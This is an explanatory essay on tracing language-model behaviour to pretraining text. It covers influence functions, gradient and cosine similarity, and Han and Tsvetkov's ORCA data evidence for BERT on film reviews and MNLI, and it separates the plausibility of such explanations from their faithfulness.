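# Pretraining Examples as Explanations of Language Models: Whether People Can Interpret Them and How to Judge Their Plausibility

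## How a model's behaviour is traced to its pretraining text

Training data attribution scores the examples a model learned from by how much each one contributed to something the model does. Most of a language model's examples are in its pretraining data, the large body of text it learns from before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Because nobody can read a corpus of that size, several methods select a tiny part of it, from ten passages to a couple of thousand, and present it as the explanation of a behaviour. A set of this kind is called *data evidence*.

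An attribution method searches a language model's pretraining data for passages that help explain its output. These passages may be about a different subject from the text the model was given. *ORCA* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2022) searched the pretraining data of BERT, a small language model by current standards, for passages that supported its judgements of film reviews. Most of the passages it found came from a collection of novels. One passage printed in the paper is about how bacteria store genes and contains the word "good". Another is about a woman in cheap lodgings who consoles herself with how "bad" things could be.

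BERT may have learned from fiction which circumstances go with "good" and which with "bad", and applied that to films. Or the passages may have nothing in common with the review beyond one word that the search happened to favour. BERT might also have given the same label even if it had never been trained on any of them. The passages look the same in all of these cases, so the reader has to know what the method computed.

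### Loss, gradients and prompts

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which pretraining sets. BERT's training procedure hides 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and BERT assigns a probability to every token that might fill each gap. Most current models predict the next token instead. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, and is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty gives about 3.0. Pretraining adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the whole corpus.

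The gradient gives the direction of each training step. A passage's gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss on that passage would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training subtracts a small multiple of this list from the parameters, and the multiplier is called the learning rate. The gradient therefore describes how training on the passage now would change the model.

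Prompting turns a task into text completion, so a pretrained model can attempt it with no further training. Han and Tsvetkov put "It was", followed by a gap, in front of each review, and counted "good" in the gap as a positive label and "bad" as a negative one. Any skill BERT shows on this task must come from pretraining, which makes the task convenient to study. The prompt also lets researchers compute a loss on the correct word in the gap. The gradient of that loss covers the same parameters as the gradient for any pretraining passage, so attribution methods can compare the two gradients parameter by parameter.

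### Removing a document, or training on it again

The most natural meaning of "this document contributed" is counterfactual. To test it, one would train a new model from scratch on everything except the document and measure how much the loss on the review increases. This change in loss is the leave-one-out effect, and if it is positive, the document supported the behaviour.

No one can measure the leave-one-out effect of every document in a pretraining corpus, because each measurement requires another pretraining run and even one run is expensive. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model and a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million examples. Measuring the effect of each example would take 365 million more runs.

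The practical alternative is to train the finished model on the document once more and measure what changes, which is called the upweighting effect. Han and Tsvetkov measure it for a whole set of passages at once. Chang and colleagues measure it for single documents with a test they call a tail-patch, in which they train the model for one step on a retrieved document and record the change in the probability of the target answer.

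Removing a text from the corpus and training on it once more can have different effects. Suppose the corpus holds a hundred near-copies of a passage. Removing one should change almost nothing, since the other ninety-nine remain, but one more step on it might shift the model noticeably. The reverse can also happen. If the model has learned a passage so thoroughly that its loss is close to zero, the gradient is close to zero too, and a further step changes almost nothing, however much the passage mattered earlier in training. Han and Tsvetkov acknowledge a version of this problem but think the risk is limited, because a model can hardly overfit to every relevant text in so large a corpus. That seems reasonable for a broad skill like judging sentiment, but less so for a fact that appears in a handful of documents. Upweighting measures what the finished model can still learn from a text, which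 is somewhat different from what it learned from that text during pretraining.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique from robust statistics. Each of the *n* training examples normally carries a weight of 1/*n* in the average loss. Give one example, *z*, a very small extra weight ε, and the parameters that minimise the average loss will shift slightly. Calculus gives the size and direction of that shift without any new training, and the shift in turn gives the change in loss on a query *z′*, such as the prompted review with its correct answer. Removing *z* altogether amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*, so the same calculation approximates the leave-one-out effect. After dropping the constant 1/*n*, which does not affect the ranking, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in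 *Under the Influence*, write the result as

I(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the loss at the trained parameters, and ∇L(*z*) and ∇L(*z′*) are its gradients on the training example and the query. H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column per parameter, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. The raised T indicates a dot product, which multiplies the query's gradient entry by entry with H⁻¹∇L(*z*) and adds up the products. A positive score means that removing *z* is predicted to raise the loss on *z′*. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because it gives the effect of adding weight to *z*, so anyone comparing scores across papers should check the sign first.

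The Hessian accounts for all the other training examples, and Koh and Liang describe it as their resistance to the change. A document has little lasting effect on the parameters in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, and a much larger effect in directions that would barely change that loss. Koh and Liang tested the formula without the Hessian on a simple classifier of handwritten ones and sevens. For a test image of a seven, it scored every training image of a seven as helpful and every training image of a one as harmful. These scores look sensible, but many of the training sevens in fact made the test image harder to classify.

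The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of a well-behaved loss. Neural network training usually does not, so the reliability of the scores has to be tested separately. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller. The methods that recur in this literature differ mostly in the replacement they use. K-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer. TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, first compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers by random projection and then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.

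### Gradient similarity, and an example with two parameters

The simplest substitute is to leave H out. This leaves the dot product of two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the same dot product by tracking how the loss on a test example changed each time the model trained on the example of interest. For one step of plain gradient descent, the loss on the test example falls by approximately the learning rate times the dot product. Their method, TracIn, adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training, whereas many later applications use only the final model.

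Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient of the film-review task is (3, 1). Candidate documents A, B and C have gradients (6, 2), (1, −3) and (10, 10). Their dot products with the task gradient are 3 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 20 for A, 0 for B and 40 for C, so C ranks first.

Many methods instead use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the gradients' directions. A now ranks first with a score of 1.0, because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the task's, while C scores 0.89. The table adds a second task, with gradient (3, −1), for comparison.

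| Document | Gradient | Dot product, task (3, 1) | Cosine, task (3, 1) | Dot product, task (3, −1) | Cosine, task (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 20 | 1.00 | 16 | 0.80 |
| B | (1, −3) | 0 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.60 |
| C | (10, 10) | 40 | 0.89 | 20 | 0.45 |

The choice of formula therefore determines which document the reader sees, though neither ranking is wrong. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on C should lower the loss on the first task by about 0.4, against 0.2 for A, so C is the more helpful document to train on next. But C's advantage comes from the size of its gradient, much of which is unrelated to the task. The second task shows the same effect, since C still has the highest dot product despite having the lowest cosine of the three documents. Putting the curvature of the loss back into the formula would change the scores again. If the curvature is 1 along the first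 parameter and 10 along the second, document B's score on the first task rises from 0 to 2.7, which makes it mildly helpful where it had seemed irrelevant.

Documents like C turn up in practice. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) looked up the five training images that most influenced an image classifier on each of 10,000 test images. With standard influence functions, the 50,000 results included only 4,869 different images, many of them mislabelled or unusual. With a relative version of the score, which divides out an example's overall effect on the model and amounts to a form of cosine similarity, the results included about 26,430 different images.

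The length of a gradient can also depend on whether it is averaged or summed over the words of a text. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which selects fine-tuning data for a target skill, averages it. Short texts then have longer gradients, so the dot product favours them, and models trained on the resulting selection did markedly worse. Chang and colleagues sum the gradients, and in their data longer texts tend to have larger ones. Both groups settled on cosine, as did Han and Tsvetkov. More recent work, such as *Influcoder* (2026) and *Select or Project?* (2026), gives the same reason for using cosine, which is that a large gradient could otherwise dominate the score. Cosine has its own bias, however. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the sources of a model's factual knowledge, 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no finite verb (datelines, for instance). They attribute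 this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

Another reason for caution about cosine is that researchers favour it partly because its results look right. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that the cosine of gradients did best among the measures it compared, but two of its three tests assessed whether the explanations were plausible. Barshan and colleagues likewise recommend their relative score partly because the examples it returns are more intuitive. A reader's impression that cosine-selected passages are sensible is therefore weaker evidence for the method, since researchers chose the formula partly by that criterion. Xia and colleagues' argument does not have this problem, because it rests on how well the trained models performed.

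### Searches that ignore gradients

Computing a gradient for every document in a corpus takes a lot of computation, and other search methods need much less. BM25, a standard retrieval formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding search uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content, and returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's. Chang and colleagues use a separate network, Gecko, which was built for this purpose. Han and Tsvetkov instead use BERT's own internal numbers at the gap it has to fill, so their search at least depends on the model under study.

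These searches serve as baselines. For the film review, BM25 would presumably return passages about films, and most people would find those a better explanation than a remark about bacteria. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same ten passages for BERT, for a model with random parameters, and for a model that had never trained on the corpus. Sensible-looking passages are therefore easy to find without the model, and a gradient method needs to provide something more.

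The choice of attribution method affects which documents are returned. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods across five tasks and seven models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods were of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's internal states, external embeddings or word overlap. Rankings agreed moderately among methods of the same kind and little between kinds, and the extent of the agreement varied with the task. The models were fine-tuned, so the figures may not carry over to pretraining, but agreement is unlikely to be much better in a corpus thousands of times larger.

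### One output or a whole task

The query in all these formulas can be a single output. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that without the training example, the model should be less confident of its prediction on a particular input. The query can also be an entire task. Han and Tsvetkov compute one gradient for all 25,000 reviews in their test set and look for passages that match it, because they think nobody could inspect separate evidence for each review.

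Pooling the reviews means scoring a document against their average gradient, so a high score may not explain each review's label. The task gradient (3, 1) in the example above could be the average of two reviews with gradients (6, 0) and (0, 2). Document A matches the average perfectly, but its cosine is 0.95 with the first review and only 0.32 with the second, so it explains the second label rather poorly. Xia and colleagues take a middle course for tasks with several parts. They average within each part, score a document against every part, and keep its best score, so that a document useful for only one part can still score highly.

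In the film-review case, then, the passages from novels are at most evidence about how BERT handles "good" and "bad" across thousands of reviews. The search did not test whether they explain the label BERT gave to any particular review.

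## Supportive evidence: a set of examples tested by accuracy, then read

Han and Tsvetkov built ORCA on the assumption that a very small part of the pretraining data affects a given task more than the rest, and that people could learn about the model by reading that part. A common kind of explanation in 2022 highlighted the important words in a model's input, but this helps little when the input doesn't contain the relevant knowledge, such as the answer to a trivia question.

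ORCA returns a set of up to 2,000 examples from BERT's corpus. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT a little more on this set to test whether its accuracy rose, then read the examples to see whether they made sense. The sets that raised accuracy most were not the ones that made the most sense, so the two evaluations are worth keeping separate.

### How a word stands for a label

In a prompt like the one for film reviews, a template turns the input into a text with a gap, and a verbalizer maps words that might fill the gap, such as "good" and "bad", to labels. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a question about speed and acceleration. The template puts "A [gap] question:" in front of it, and the verbalizer maps the word "science" to the science label. "Physics" would fit the gap just as well, but a verbalizer with one word per label ignores any probability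 the model gives to "physics".

Han and Tsvetkov used one word per label. Their film reviews come from the IMDB dataset. In their other task, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The MNLI template puts the gap between the two sentences, and the verbalizer maps "yes" to entailment, "no" to contradiction and "maybe" to neutral.

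The label word with the highest probability decides the label, even if that probability is very low. If BERT gives "good" a probability of 0.03 and "bad" 0.02, the review counts as positive, even though 95% of the probability went to other words. A small change in the relative probabilities of two common words can therefore change the labels of many reviews at once.

### Scoring a set by the accuracy it adds

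Han and Tsvetkov write S for the data evidence and Q(S) for its quality:

Q(S) = accuracy of BERT after extra training on S − accuracy of the original BERT

A set with a high Q(S) is supportive. Q(S) measures the effect of upweighting the set, and a high value is not evidence against the data outside it. Han and Tsvetkov point out that some text may help BERT with grammar, which every task requires, and that their search would be unlikely to pick such text.

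A set of examples with high influence scores is not necessarily supportive. Han and Tsvetkov cite as a warning the negative result of a similar, earlier experiment by Kocijan and Bowman (2020). They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, then used influence functions to estimate how each SNLI example affected the model's loss on MNLI. By this estimate, about 40% of the examples were helpful. Training on those alone made RoBERTa much worse at MNLI, even though the scores were computed on the same MNLI examples used to test it. Training only on the examples with the worst scores hurt performance about as much. Examples from the middle of the ranking did as well as a random selection or slightly better, and no subset beat the full dataset.

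Both ends of the ranking differed too much from a random selection for the scores to be noise. But when Kocijan and Bowman read the filtered data, they found no pattern that could explain the drop. None of the technical explanations they considered seemed sufficient either. The top-scoring examples may have been too similar to train on by themselves, but this is a guess that their experiment did not test.

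Q(S) is a gentler test because BERT keeps everything it learned from the full corpus and is then trained further on the selected examples. ORCA also tries to avoid selecting near-identical examples.

### Twenty rounds of a hundred examples

Han and Tsvetkov had limited computing resources, so they chose the large version of BERT, which was small by the standards of the time, and searched a random 0.5% of its pretraining data. The sample held 52,640 passages of 512 tokens each. BERT normally predicts all the hidden tokens of a passage in parallel, but Han and Tsvetkov treated each hidden token as a separate example, so that the search could show which word it helps to predict. This gave them 3,924,635 candidates, or about 75 per passage. Nobody could test every possible set of 2,000, since the number of such sets has roughly 7,450 digits. ORCA builds one set step by step instead:

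1. Compute the task gradient over all the test examples together. The first round uses the original BERT, and later rounds use the model from step 4.
2. Compute the gradient of each candidate's own loss, and rank the candidates by the cosine between their gradients and the task gradient.
3. Add the top 100 to the set.
4. Go back to the original BERT and train it on the whole set so far, in random order and in batches of 16. The result is the model for the next round.

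After 20 rounds, the set has 2,000 examples, and the last training run has updated BERT's parameters 125 times. Q(S) uses the accuracy of the model at the end of that run.

Working in rounds should make the set more varied. Once BERT has trained on the first hundred examples, it has learned some of what they can teach it about the task, so the task gradient changes and the next search should favour examples that help in other ways. ORCA has two variants, which differ only in step 2. The default always computes the candidates' gradients on the original BERT, which Han and Tsvetkov thought might keep the search stable. The "no lagging" variant computes them on the latest model.

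The search uses the correct labels of the test examples, and Q(S) then measures accuracy on the same examples. Because the search pools 25,000 reviews into one gradient, ORCA probably could not tailor the set to individual reviews. But it could exploit any information in the labels about BERT's systematic errors, and Han and Tsvetkov did not hold out any reviews to check for this. They and other colleagues later adapted the method to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

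### What the extra training did to accuracy

Han and Tsvetkov compared ORCA with three other ways to choose the extra data. The first was a random sample. The second, "embedding neighbours", took 1,000 task examples, filled the gap in each with the correct label word, and looked for the pretraining passages in which BERT's embedding at the hidden word was most similar. The third was ORCA with these embeddings in place of gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs wherever there was extra training.

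| Extra training data | IMDB | MNLI | IMDB, tuned prompt | MNLI, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 73.5 | 43.7 | 87.8 | 70.2 |
| Random examples | 71.3 | 42.6 | 86.1 | 69.1 |
| Embedding neighbours | 76.6 | 45.2 | 86.5 | 68.9 |
| ORCA with embeddings | 75.1 | 43.7 | 87.8 | 68.5 |
| ORCA, no lagging | 84.5 | 45.5 | 87.7 | 68.8 |
| ORCA, default | 84.3 | 46.1 | 88.1 | 68.6 |

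On IMDB, default ORCA cut BERT's errors by about two fifths, so BERT labeled about 2,700 more reviews correctly. Random examples lowered accuracy by about two points, so a little more training on ordinary text does not explain the gain. Much of the improvement came early. In a single run of the default variant, accuracy was already 81.6% when the set held no more than 500 examples, and it ended at about 85%.

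The MNLI results are much less convincing. Guessing among three equally common labels would score 33%, and ORCA raised BERT's accuracy from 43.7% to at most 46.1%. The no-lagging variant beat embedding neighbours by only 0.3 points, which is within the chance variation expected on a test of 9,815 sentence pairs.

The last two columns show the results after Han and Tsvetkov first tuned the prompt. They put a sequence of adjustable numbers in front of the template and trained those numbers on labelled examples (100 per label for IMDB and 10,000 per label for MNLI), leaving BERT almost unchanged. With the tuned prompt, default ORCA raised accuracy on IMDB by 0.3 points, and no other set raised it. On MNLI every set lowered accuracy, and random examples lowered it least. Han and Tsvetkov suggest that a tuned prompt is so specialised that the pretraining data can add little.

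Tuning the prompt on two hundred labelled reviews brought BERT to 87.8% without teaching it much new about language, so the pretrained model could already tell most good reviews from bad ones. The plain "It was" template made poor use of this skill. ORCA's 84.3% is lower than the tuned prompt's score, so the extra training may only have made the existing skill easier to use through that template rather than supplied it, although Han and Tsvetkov do not draw this conclusion.

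### What the examples contain

About 23.5% of the candidates came from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and the rest from Wikipedia. On IMDB, the novels supplied 64.1% of the default variant's examples and 92.6% of the no-lagging variant's. On MNLI, they supplied 99.0% and 92.9%. Han and Tsvetkov conclude that BERT relies substantially on the novels for both tasks. They find this fairly natural for film reviews, since fiction is full of strong feelings and Wikipedia aims at a neutral point of view. For MNLI, they suspect the label words are the reason, because "yes" and "maybe" are rare in an encyclopaedia. They also doubt whether relying on novels is reasonable for MNLI, since Wikipedia is the better source of facts. That doubt is a little odd, because MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and a novel can illustrate that as well as an encyclopaedia can.

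Their suspicion about the label words deserves more weight than they give it. If ORCA mostly selects places where BERT has to predict "yes" or "maybe", it will select novels because those words are common in dialogue, even if the rest of the passage matters little. The share of novels in its selection should be compared with their share among all the candidates whose hidden word is a label word, which must be well above 23.5%. Pretraining BERT without the novels would test the claim directly.

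Han and Tsvetkov also counted the hidden words. The next table sets their counts beside the gain in accuracy.

| Task and method | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of hidden words that are label words | Distinct hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, embedding neighbours | 3.1 | 94.8% | 11 |
| IMDB, ORCA, no lagging | 11.0 | 90.0% | 91 |
| IMDB, ORCA, default | 10.8 | 55.9% | 285 |
| MNLI, embedding neighbours | 1.5 | 58.3% | 258 |
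| MNLI, ORCA, no lagging | 1.8 | 69.1% | 176 |
| MNLI, ORCA, default | 2.4 | 59.4% | 125 |

In every set, more than half of the hidden words are the label words. On IMDB, other frequent words include near-synonyms such as "horrible", "worse" and "terrible", along with stray punctuation marks and the letter "n". "Poisonous" is among the ten most frequent for the no-lagging variant. On MNLI, the frequent words include "perhaps", "probably", "has", "in" and "big". Han and Tsvetkov judge the hidden words reasonable for both tasks. That is easy to accept for film reviews, but "in" and "big" have no obvious connection with entailment.

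The prevalence of label words also limits what the evidence can explain. If the label words had been "great" and "terrible", ORCA would presumably have returned mostly passages containing those words. The evidence explains how BERT performs the task with two particular words, and only a second search with different words would show how much of it concerns sentiment in general.

For MNLI, Han and Tsvetkov print three passages, all dialogue from fiction. In one, a man frees a woman from her ropes and asks whether she can walk, "hoping the answer was yes". In another, a woman answers "no!" when someone asks whether she thinks herself his inferior. In the third, a man wonders aloud whether something is his fault, and the hidden word is "maybe". Han and Tsvetkov concede that these passages are less clearly linked to entailment than the film-review passages are to sentiment. The "no" passage comes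 closest, because the woman rejects a stated claim, much as a contradiction does. In the third passage, the sentence before the hidden word also begins with "maybe", so BERT could fill the gap by repeating a word, without reasoning about whether one statement follows from another. A reader looking for entailment could probably find it in these examples, but they can also be read as ordinary dialogue.

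Han and Tsvetkov's remaining check was whether the text around the hidden word resembled the task texts. They used MAUVE, an automatic measure of how similar two collections of text are. It compares language-model embeddings and may pick up topic and style. A score near 1 means that the collections are almost indistinguishable. The training and test reviews of IMDB score 0.998 against each other, and the two parts of MNLI score 0.997. The selected passages scored between 0.512 and 0.577 against the task texts, whether Han and Tsvetkov used the whole passage or only the words near the hidden one. In most cases, random passages scored at least as high.

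These scores make it unlikely that BERT had simply memorised texts like the test examples, at least within the 0.5% sample. Han and Tsvetkov infer that the useful signal in the context is too subtle for MAUVE to detect. But the context may also contribute little, with most of the useful signal coming from the hidden word. Training BERT on the same hidden words in randomly chosen passages would test this.

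Han and Tsvetkov did all of this reading themselves, knowing which method had produced each set. They ran no study with other readers, but suggested evaluation by experts in the task as future work.

### Equal accuracy, different stories

A reader who had to choose between the IMDB sets without seeing the accuracies would probably pick the embedding neighbours. Nearly 95% of their hidden words are "good" or "bad", and the rest are words like "excellent" and "disappointment". Yet this set raised accuracy by only three points, while the default ORCA set, with its punctuation marks and 285 different words, raised it by almost eleven. The embedding set looks tidy largely because the search compares BERT's internal numbers at a position where the correct word is visible, so it returns other places with the same word.

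Accuracy also doesn't settle what the evidence means. The two ORCA variants differ by 0.2 points on IMDB, which is too little to separate them. But about 720 of the default variant's 2,000 examples come from Wikipedia, against about 150 for the no-lagging variant. Someone who saw only the no-lagging set would conclude that BERT learned sentiment almost entirely from fiction, whereas the default set suggests that it also learned a considerable amount from Wikipedia. Q(S) gives no reason to prefer either account. Both might be partly right, because a corpus of this size surely contains many uses of "good" and "bad" that BERT could learn from, and many different sets could then produce the same improvement. In that case, the share of novels in a set depends partly on a detail of the algorithm and is not a stable fact about BERT.

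On MNLI the two variants do draw mostly on the same source, with more than nine tenths of each one's examples coming from novels. But MNLI also has the smallest accuracy gain and the passages that are hardest to connect with the skill. The overlap in source could easily come from the label words that both variants share.

Sindlinger and colleagues later ran a more controlled test of gradient similarity, a score close to ORCA's. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical construction. They could then identify queries that the first model could answer only because of those sentences, and check whether the score ranked the sentences highly. Across the three influence methods they tested, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or construction. So an example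 that looks irrelevant may still be a good one. Han and Tsvetkov had no comparable way to find out which of ORCA's odd examples were of this kind, because they never removed anything from BERT's corpus.

### Data that mattered earlier in training

Like any upweighting test, Q(S) can miss text that BERT had already learned thoroughly. Han and Tsvetkov said it would be better to run the test on checkpoints saved during pretraining, but they lacked the resources. Later research suggests that training history matters more than they assumed.

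*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much the final loss would change if an example were removed from the particular step at which the model trained on it. For Pythia, a 410-million-parameter language model, average influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. In a related experiment, choosing better data during less than the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. The paper also shows mathematically that later examples on the same subject reduce the influence of an earlier one, because they can teach the model the same thing.

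An example can change from helpful to harmful during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a toy network to learn the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. Lee and colleagues also found sudden changes of influence in language models, for instance among delimiter tokens, but the clear reversal from helpful to harmful comes from the toy network.

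Neither study looked at BERT or sentiment, but they make it quite possible that BERT learned early on, from some text, that "good" and "bad" are opposites in the same kind of sentence, and that ORCA could not find this text because the finished model had nothing more to learn from it. The examples ORCA did find would then show what BERT still lacked.

### Recalibrating the label words

A more mundane possibility is that the extra training mainly corrected the balance between "good" and "bad". Suppose that, averaged over all reviews, BERT gives "good" a probability of 0.08 and "bad" 0.02, because "good" is the more common word after "It was". For a mildly negative review it gives 0.06 and 0.04. The label is wrong because "good" is still more probable, even though "bad" is twice as likely as usual and "good" is less likely. Dividing each probability by its average gives 0.75 for "good" and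 2.0 for "bad", which corrects the label without any new knowledge about films or sentiment.

Corrections of this kind can produce gains of about the size that ORCA achieved:

- Hu and colleagues divided each label word's probability by its average over 200 unlabelled texts. RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB rose from 86.4% to 91.6%, with no training at all.
- Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, reweighted the label words so that a model used each label equally often. Averaged over many templates and label words, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 93.1% on IMDB and from 43.5% to 69.8% on MNLI. Their model, FlanT5, had already had training on similar tasks, so these figures are a weaker guide to BERT.
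- He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, used a single training step on 32 meaningless inputs, such as "This is an example sentence." The step pushed RoBERTa towards equal probabilities for the label words and changed only about 0.1% of its parameters. The average score over eight classification tasks rose from 44.3 to 54.0.

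The experiment by He and colleagues is the most relevant to ORCA, because the inputs carried no information about any task. Those 32 sentences would have had a high Q(S) if someone had presented them as data evidence, but nobody could have learned anything from them about where RoBERTa's skills came from.

Some signs suggest that ORCA did the same thing with real passages. Its search had access to the correct labels, and the task gradient should lean towards whichever label word BERT gives too little probability. The most frequent hidden word is "bad" in both ORCA sets for IMDB and "maybe" in both sets for MNLI. Liusie and colleagues found that FlanT5 chose the neutral label too rarely on SNLI, and "maybe" is the neutral word. If BERT had the same bias, we would expect "maybe" to appear often in the MNLI sets.

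The embedding neighbours provide some evidence against this explanation. Their hidden words are also almost all "good" and "bad", yet training on them raised accuracy by only three points, so practice on the label words is not enough by itself. But that method looked for neighbours of both positive and negative reviews, and probably found a fairly even mixture, which would do little to correct an imbalance. Han and Tsvetkov give the order of the most frequent words but not their counts, and they report BERT's accuracy but not how often it predicted each label. If the original BERT and the further-trained BERT were recalibrated in the same way and compared again, any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the balance of the words.

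### Repeated examples and shared credit

Han and Tsvetkov define Q(S) as the effect of training BERT on each selected example one more time. But because they searched such a small sample, they allowed ORCA to select the same example again in every round. An example could therefore appear up to 20 times in the set, and BERT would train on it that many times. The no-lagging set for IMDB contains 91 distinct hidden words and the default set 285, so each has at least that many distinct examples, but the number of distinct examples in each could still be far below 2,000. Repetition affects the reading as well as the accuracy. If a few dozen passages from novels recur in many rounds, the share of novels in the set reflects those passages more than it reflects BookCorpus.

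Q(S) also measures only the set as a whole. The set raised accuracy by eleven points, but either the passage about bacteria or the one about cheap lodgings might have contributed nothing, or even done slight harm that other examples offset. Han and Tsvetkov could have removed a passage, repeated the 125 updates and measured the difference, but the effect of one passage among 2,000 would probably be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

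## Plausible, faithful and useful: different judgements of the same evidence

ORCA's examples improved accuracy, and Han and Tsvetkov offered an interpretation of them, but neither establishes that BERT's original behaviour depended on those examples. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for often conflating two properties of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

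Data evidence is therefore plausible if it strikes a reader as a sensible explanation of the behaviour, and faithful if the behaviour really does depend on what the model learned from those passages. Any combination is possible:

- Evidence can be plausible and faithful. A model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the evidence is a handful of sentences that name Warsaw as the capital, and a model trained without them gets the answer wrong.
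- It can be plausible and unfaithful. BM25 returns the same sentences for a second model, which never trained on them and learned the answer from another corpus.
- It can be faithful and implausible. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Faithful evidence would then consist of sentences without any such phrase, and many readers would think them beside the point.
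- It can be neither. A bug shifts every document number by one, and the reader sees ten unrelated passages that had no effect on the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the second combination. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but inaccurate explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

They also want to keep human judgement out of assessments of faithfulness. Someone who understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation, so readers can judge only its plausibility. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) makes this restriction explicit. Its rubric for written explanations has a criterion for plausibility but none for fidelity, because fidelity concerns the internal workings of particular models.

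Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This graded approach suits explanations that use pretraining examples, because they omit nearly all of the model's training data.

One test of faithfulness in the literature does not suit explanations made of pretraining examples. Under this test, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. But two models can make the same decisions after learning from different corpora, and faithful explanations should then differ between them.

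### Accuracy, topic and usefulness

Supportiveness concerns the effect of further training. A set of examples can be supportive without being plausible or faithful, like the 32 meaningless sentences of He and colleagues.

BM25 can measure the topical similarity between two texts without any model. Topical similarity often makes evidence plausible, but a reader might also accept a passage on a different topic, such as a disappointing marriage, as an explanation of how BERT judges films.

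Usefulness depends on what someone does with the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on any prediction. Evidence from training data could work the same way if a search happened to return on-topic passages mostly for correct answers. So an improvement in people's decisions shows that the evidence helped them, but doesn't show whether it is faithful.

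### The first link: from the data to the score

Suppose a reader looks at ORCA's passages and concludes that BERT learned sentiment from emotional fiction. This explanation is faithful only if the score used to select the passages tracks how they affected the model, and if the passages scored highly because they were emotional fiction.

Researchers have mostly studied the first link, by comparing influence scores with the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores and the retraining results put the examples in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For a network with one hidden layer, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on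 large parameters during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, even the retraining results were noisy.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that the scores often disagree with retraining but disputed that they are simply wrong. They divided the disagreement into five parts:

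1. Retraining from a random start can lead to quite different parameters, whereas the influence function only considers small movements from the finished ones.
2. To make the Hessian invertible, practical methods add a damping term, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters.
3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
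4. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
5. Software solves the resulting equations only approximately.

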